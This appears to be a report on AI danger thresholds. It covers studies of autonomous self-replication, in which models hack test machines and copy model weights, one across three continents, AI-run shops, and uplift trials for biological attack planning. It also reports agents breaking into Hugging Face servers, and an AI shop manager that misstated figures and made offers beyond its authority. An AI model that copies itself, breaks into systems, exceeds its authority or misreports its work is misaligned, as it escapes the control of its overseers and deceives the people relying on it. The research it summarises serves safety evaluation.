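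Failures on borderline tasks can add up. If the results were independent, failing five of them would bring the 50% down to about 1%, but they wouldn't be fully independent, because a single weakness could cause several of the failures. The researcher used similar reasoning in choosing several different ways to earn money, so that a system past the threshold would probably manage at least one. The sketch suggests a rule on this basis, under which a developer would make sure that nobody could use its models to build an agent that passed a set fraction of the borderline tasks, such as half.

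### From single skills to working copies

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents completed the task in 9 of 48 runs, and all nine came from four of the easiest tasks, such as looking up a figure on Wikipedia. None managed to install GPT-J. One agent, which had to make its own software restart after any failure, issued a command that could have shut that software down permanently.

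When an agent refused a task, the testers edited its reply so that the agent would continue, to measure ability rather than inclination. They judged these agents to be far below the threshold, but warned that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". One reason for caution is that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless rather than to replicate.

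RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the separate skills that a system would need to copy itself across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running, which is a little surprising because installing and running copies is mostly software work. The tests may simplify the earlier stages more. For example, a mock identity check is probably easier to pass than a real bank's.

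In reality, a system would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to without prompting.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the copying process from start to finish and concluded that existing systems had already passed the "self-replication red line". One open model succeeded in 70% of runs. But it already had access to the machine it copied itself to, and it didn't have to earn any money, so this red line is much lower than the 2023 threshold.

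*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of the task, in which the model had to break into a deliberately insecure test machine and set up a working copy of a language model there. The table excludes runs in which the model refused (46 of 82 for GPT-5.4).

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
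| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model called Qwen instead. Smaller Qwen models copied their own weights. In one experiment, a Qwen model spread to three other machines in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

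Scores on separate skills would have been misleading here. Opus 4.5 got into the test machine in all 37 runs and copied the files in 32, but only six runs ended with a working copy. An evaluator who had tested only the first two steps would have thought it much closer to replication than it was. GPT-5.1's 85 failures may have been strong evidence that it could not replicate, but they could have led an evaluator to underestimate a successor released four months later, which succeeded a third of the time.

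Air and colleagues made several parts of the task easy. Each target had suitable hardware, one known kind of weakness and no defences, and the model knew where to find it. They expect that finding such machines on the real internet would be the main obstacle. None of the models had to earn money. But installing a language model on another computer was one of the nearly necessary tasks of 2023, and Opus 4.6 usually managed this after breaking in, with a much larger model than GPT-J. Evaluators can therefore no longer take reassurance from leading models failing that task.

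### AI systems that run shops

In the best-known real experiment in earning money, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 and lost money. Anthropic reports that the system turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

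Newer models and better tools improved the business, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes a message from an AI manager that put revenue at $2,649.20, against a quarterly target of $15,000. These figures are a little unreliable, since the same message understates the remaining gap by $63.55. Making the system check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes, so weak elicitation had caused part of the earlier failure.

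People still did a lot of the work. They delivered goods and stacked shelves, and they checked every purchase because the system had no access to a payment interface. The system also got into legal difficulties. It offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It was also ready to sign a kind of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958. However, many of its customers were employees who tried to trick it for fun, and an ordinary shop would have fewer customers like that.

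Simulations allow larger businesses and repeated runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI system runs a simulated vending machine. It can email suppliers and check its balance, but it has to ask a second agent to stock the machine, much as a system running a real machine would have to ask a person. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models 20 simulated machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan, let it trade for 180 days, and compared the models with a conventional program that followed fixed rules for ordering and pricing.

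| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Gain per dollar spent on running the model (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

Every run ended with more money than it began with. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the lowest return per dollar, gained well over a hundred times what it cost to run. The models seem to easily meet the part of the 2023 threshold that requires a system to earn more than its upkeep, but the simulation supplied the machines, warehouse, staff and customers, which a system acting alone would find hardest to get. Success in this simulation is also weak evidence of general ability, because a rule-based program that could do nothing else beat four of the five models.

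Growth also showed no sign of accelerating. Daily gains were smaller near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, perhaps partly because the models couldn't buy more machines.

How fast copies could multiply depends on what each copy earns compared with what it costs, so the last column matters more here than final assets. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but cost about 80 times as much to run. A cheap model could therefore multiply faster than an expensive one that is better at business, provided there was enough work for all the copies. Comparing the models' profits with a human shopkeeper's would not show this. AutoVend also has no human baseline, so its results don't test premise 2.

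### What a person has and an AI system lacks

An AI system lacks the legal identity, bank account and body that a person starts with. This lowers the limit on the harm it could do, because it would have to deceive a bank or find somebody to open an account for it. People reading test results can easily miss this handicap, because testers often remove it. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, gave their agents most of the accounts they needed because the agents often failed to open their own.

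The need for hardware also lowers the limit on an AI system's capacity for harm. A person can work on an old laptop, but the strongest models may need a large amount of specialised equipment that costs money from the first day. Smaller models are less constrained. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run some of the Qwen models at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $730 to $1,460 a month, which is less than many people need to live on.

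Other differences from humans raise the limit on what an AI system could acquire. A system needs no wages or sleep, so it can work continuously and spend all its profit on running more copies. Deleting one copy also leaves the others running, whereas arresting a lone fraudster usually ends the business.

An AI system's handicaps don't cancel out its advantages, because the handicaps apply mainly when it acts alone. If it works for a malicious person, that person can supply a name, an account and physical labor, and the system keeps its advantages. A system acting alone might also hire or persuade people to supply these things. Some ways of getting computing power require no money or identity. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran programs on the company's servers without paying for them.

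### Whether the threshold limits danger

AI safety researchers disagree about how informative the replication threshold is. Some think that ruling out replication mostly rules out direct danger from a system acting by itself. In their view, a system that can support and copy itself needs only a moderate ability to improve itself before the situation becomes alarming. Evaluators would find the ability to self-improve hard to rule out, because a system might improve in so many ways.

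Others see the threshold as only a convenient proxy for danger. They argue that most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power, whereas the more plausible routes to catastrophe require expert or superhuman hacking. A defender of the threshold replied that replication would take a decent but not outstanding software engineer.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the threshold is low, reaching it is weak evidence of danger, as the critics say. But falling short of it is reassuring, because a system that can't do what a decent engineer can is unlikely to manage expert hacking. The critics' point is therefore a stronger objection to using the threshold as an alarm than to using it for reassurance.

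They also disagree about what would happen after a system had passed it. The critics expect self-copying systems to have far less computing power than the leading companies, and so to fall behind unless the companies slowed down. They argue that a world that could agree on such a slowdown could probably also cut off most of the self-copying systems' computing power, and that more copies would be easier to find. The defenders answer that a great many of the world's chips are untracked, and that governments have struggled to eliminate hacker groups and insurgencies despite great effort. One defender guessed that powerful AI systems at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

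The defenders claim only that shutting down all such systems might be difficult. They don't say that the systems could compete with a large company for chips, or that replication alone would let them do massive damage. But even this limited claim is a serious problem for the ceiling argument. Kinniment and colleagues point out that evaluators would have to consider what a system could achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of which might be working on better versions of themselves. No test with a fixed budget and a time limit can measure that, and there is no comparable person to use as a reference.

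Even as a limit, the threshold doesn't cover some kinds of harm. Both sides of the debate accepted that a system unable to survive by itself could still do serious harm from inside the company that built it, using access the company had granted. The threshold also leaves out harm that people do with a model's advice, as does METR's later one-hour bound.

Two leading companies have meanwhile stopped using replication as a formal threshold. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, changed it in 2024 to a checkpoint that did not require them, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the risks that can delay a release to a category for further research.

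## A person with the internet compared with a person helped by AI

Someone who wanted to cause serious harm with an AI system could do the parts of the work they are good at and get the system's help with the rest. The ceiling argument doesn't cover this case, because it compares a system working alone with a person working alone.

### One missing skill

Suppose the library's job becomes harder because somebody has to write the conversion program and also decide which old records describe the same book. Matching the records takes years of familiarity with the collection. The table gives invented chances of success.

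| | Writes a working program | Finds the duplicates | Finishes the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| AI system | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Librarian | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Librarian with the AI system | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The last column is the product of the other two, assuming that the two parts succeed or fail independently. In the last row, the librarian leaves the programming to the system and finds the duplicates herself.

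With the system's help, the librarian is six times as likely to finish as the administrator, and 60 times as likely as she was alone, even though the system is worse than the administrator at both parts. The administrator's performance could therefore serve as an upper limit for the system alone, but not for the librarian using it. The administrator would gain nothing from the same system.

In the formal version of the argument, let qᵢ be the user's score on task i. If the user and the system can rely on whichever of them is better at each task, their combined score on task i is the larger of aᵢ and qᵢ. To keep the pair under the ceiling, the reference person has to match both the user and the system on every task. For a model sold to the public, that person would have to be at least as good as every customer on every task. Such a person probably doesn't exist, and nobody could assume that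 they would be harmless.

A model's failure to match a professional overall is therefore only slightly reassuring. None of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but a model that falls short of that standard can still write the one program that somebody needs.

### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people of similar skill and randomly give half of them the internet and the other half the internet plus an AI system. Both groups attempt the same task in the same amount of time. Ideally, the graders don't know who had AI. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't, so without random assignment the comparison could partly measure that difference. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) drew up 33 guidelines for such trials, adapted from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology.

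The internet-only group's results show what people like the recruits can do with those resources in that time. They don't set an upper limit for people without AI, since someone more able, more determined or less hurried might do much better. The AI-assisted group's results don't set an upper limit on how much a model can help either, because the participants may have used it badly.

A trial also can't measure how many people would try to cause harm. If a helpful model led ten times as many people to try, about ten times as many would succeed, even if the model didn't improve anyone's chances.

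### Trials with written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial at RAND that used language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers role-played planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two models. Each person could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts then rated the viability of the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily have been chance. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

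With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two extra teams who knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last, although both had a model. A third extra team, good at getting around models' safeguards, had the highest score. But Mouton and colleagues attribute much of its success to careful reading of academic papers, and its plan got a less thorough review.

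OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students each answered five research questions. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is hard to say whether experts benefit more than students, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

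Anthropic found a bigger effect in a trial reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold increase would add significant risk. The result was below the lower figure, but close enough that it contributed to the company's decision to release the model with extra protections.

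These three trials can't show how quickly the risk grew, because they used different tasks, participants and scoring. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises the existing studies, including those by OpenAI and Anthropic, for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

### Novices in a laboratory

Because a plan is of little use to somebody who can't carry it out, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and they had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The only teaching they received was safety training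 and a four-hour introduction to using language models, and the instructions gave only the goal of each task.

The study randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

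This is evidence against a fivefold increase, at least for these people and models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% grew human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Analyzing all five tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. However, the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and they had not planned this analysis in advance.

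The internet-only group also matters for premise 1 of the ceiling argument. Five novices completed the core tasks with no teacher and no AI, and the true completion rate for such people could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. An evaluator who assumed that no untrained person could do this work would have been wrong. However, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do the same at home.

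### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

In a written test, people can copy the model's text into their answers. OpenAI noted that models tend to write long answers with many relevant details, while people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find. Part of the apparent gain from AI help may therefore come from how much people wrote rather than what they knew.

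In a laboratory, people have to act on what they read, and a mistake can ruin the experiment. A specialist may notice a wrong answer, but a novice often can't. On the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the study, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

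The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, points out that such trials measure people's ability to use a model as well as the model's ability. People may need months to learn to use a model well, and other companies may need months to build tools around it. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Still, the result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk.

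In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn from a teacher. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and argue that language models can describe the elements of such success in words.

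The laboratory trial partly supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. But few people in either group finished all the core tasks, so practical work remained a serious obstacle even for those who could ask a model. One successful bomb-maker shows that a determined person can overcome such obstacles, but we can't estimate from a single case how often that happens.

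### The moving baseline

All these trials compared people using AI with people using the internet without AI. Outside a trial, people already have earlier models. If evaluators include those models in the baseline, each new model may seem to add little risk even as the total grows.

Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the model before it, and a company takes extra precautions only if a release makes success at least 1.5 times as likely. The company would never take those precautions, even though after ten releases the novice would be 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as likely to succeed as at the start. A 1% chance would have become about 6%.

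*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers and governments to judge whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" by comparing it with an appropriate base case, and to leave a margin of safety for uncertainty. The right base case depends on the decision. A threshold meant to limit the total risk needs a fixed base case, such as the tools of a particular year. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's framework compares the company's models with the tools available in 2021.

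With a moving base case, the comparison instead tests whether withholding one particular model would protect anyone. If a free model already gives the same help, withholding another may achieve very little. This is a fair point about a single release, but every company can make it about its competitors' models, and if they all do, the comparison won't stop any of them from releasing a model.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot didn't measure what either model adds to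 an unaided person. If two more models each brought a similar gain, people with the newest would be about 5.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, but still only about 1.8 times as fast as people with the model just before it.

It is becoming hard to find people who will work without AI. METR's first study of experienced software developers, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. METR began a larger study that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reported that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so the study likely underestimated AI's benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who joined.

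*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a way around this problem. Evaluators would estimate how long a task would have taken a person without AI in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs code in that language). They would then time somebody doing it with the latest model. Testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000 by the post's estimate, which assumes 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI. The baseline would be a guess, but comparisons between models would still be sound, because a guess of twice the true time for a task would double the measured speed-up for every model.

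### Thresholds that name a person's skill

Several company thresholds specify who would receive the help. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. A model can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4 concerned people with basic technical training, while its current threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts.

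The ceiling argument treats a person's skill as a limit on what the system can do, whereas these thresholds use skill to describe the person the system helps. A model can therefore be far worse than any expert and still cross a threshold for novices. Another model might be of little use to novices because they can't spot its mistakes, but valuable to an expert who can.

A word like "novice" is also imprecise. Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, although few had any practical experience. A trial with history students might have found a lower baseline and a different effect. Developers who define a threshold with such a word therefore have to say how much training, time and money the person has.

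The laboratory trial provides little direct evidence about experts. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

### Harmful uplift as the main measure

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to treat harmful uplift as a core safety measure. In their view, the usual tests show whether a model produces dangerous text, but not whether people could do more harm with it. They would add a third group to the standard trial, in which the AI system attempts the task alone. If H is the performance of people alone, A that of the AI alone, and B that of people with AI, they calculate two ratios:

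- uplift, U = B / H
- synergy, S = B / max(H, A)

In the library example, U is 54 / 0.9 = 60 and S is 54 / 3 = 18. Because S is high, we know the librarian isn't just handing in the system's work. If U were high but S were close to 1, the system could do about as well without her.

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. A small trial could easily produce this result by chance. Suppose people have a 5% chance of success with or without AI. With 20 people in each group, there is about a 23% chance that nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it.

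Equal ratios can also represent very different increases in danger. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a U of 5, but the second would produce 150 times as many additional successes among the same number of people. Evaluators should therefore report the success rates as well as the ratio.

The proposal's most useful advice is about statistics. In a safety trial, missing a real effect is worse than reporting a false one, which is the error researchers usually worry about most. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a U of 5. A developer who claims a model is safe would have to show that any effect is smaller than an agreed limit, rather than just report no significant difference, as the RAND trial did.

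Such trials are slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti suggests about two large trials a year to check the results of cheaper tests. That schedule assumes a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model. Vaccaro and colleagues would use models' scores on standard tests to predict how much uplift the models provide, and run new trials mainly as spot checks or when a prediction looked worrying.

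The laboratory trial shows why such predictions could be wrong. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on practical questions in their own specialties, yet novices with access to o3 and other leading models were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Predictions could also underestimate how much models help if people became better at using them while the test scores stayed the same. Righetti advises companies not to wait for a trial to show that they need safeguards, because building reliable ones takes months too.
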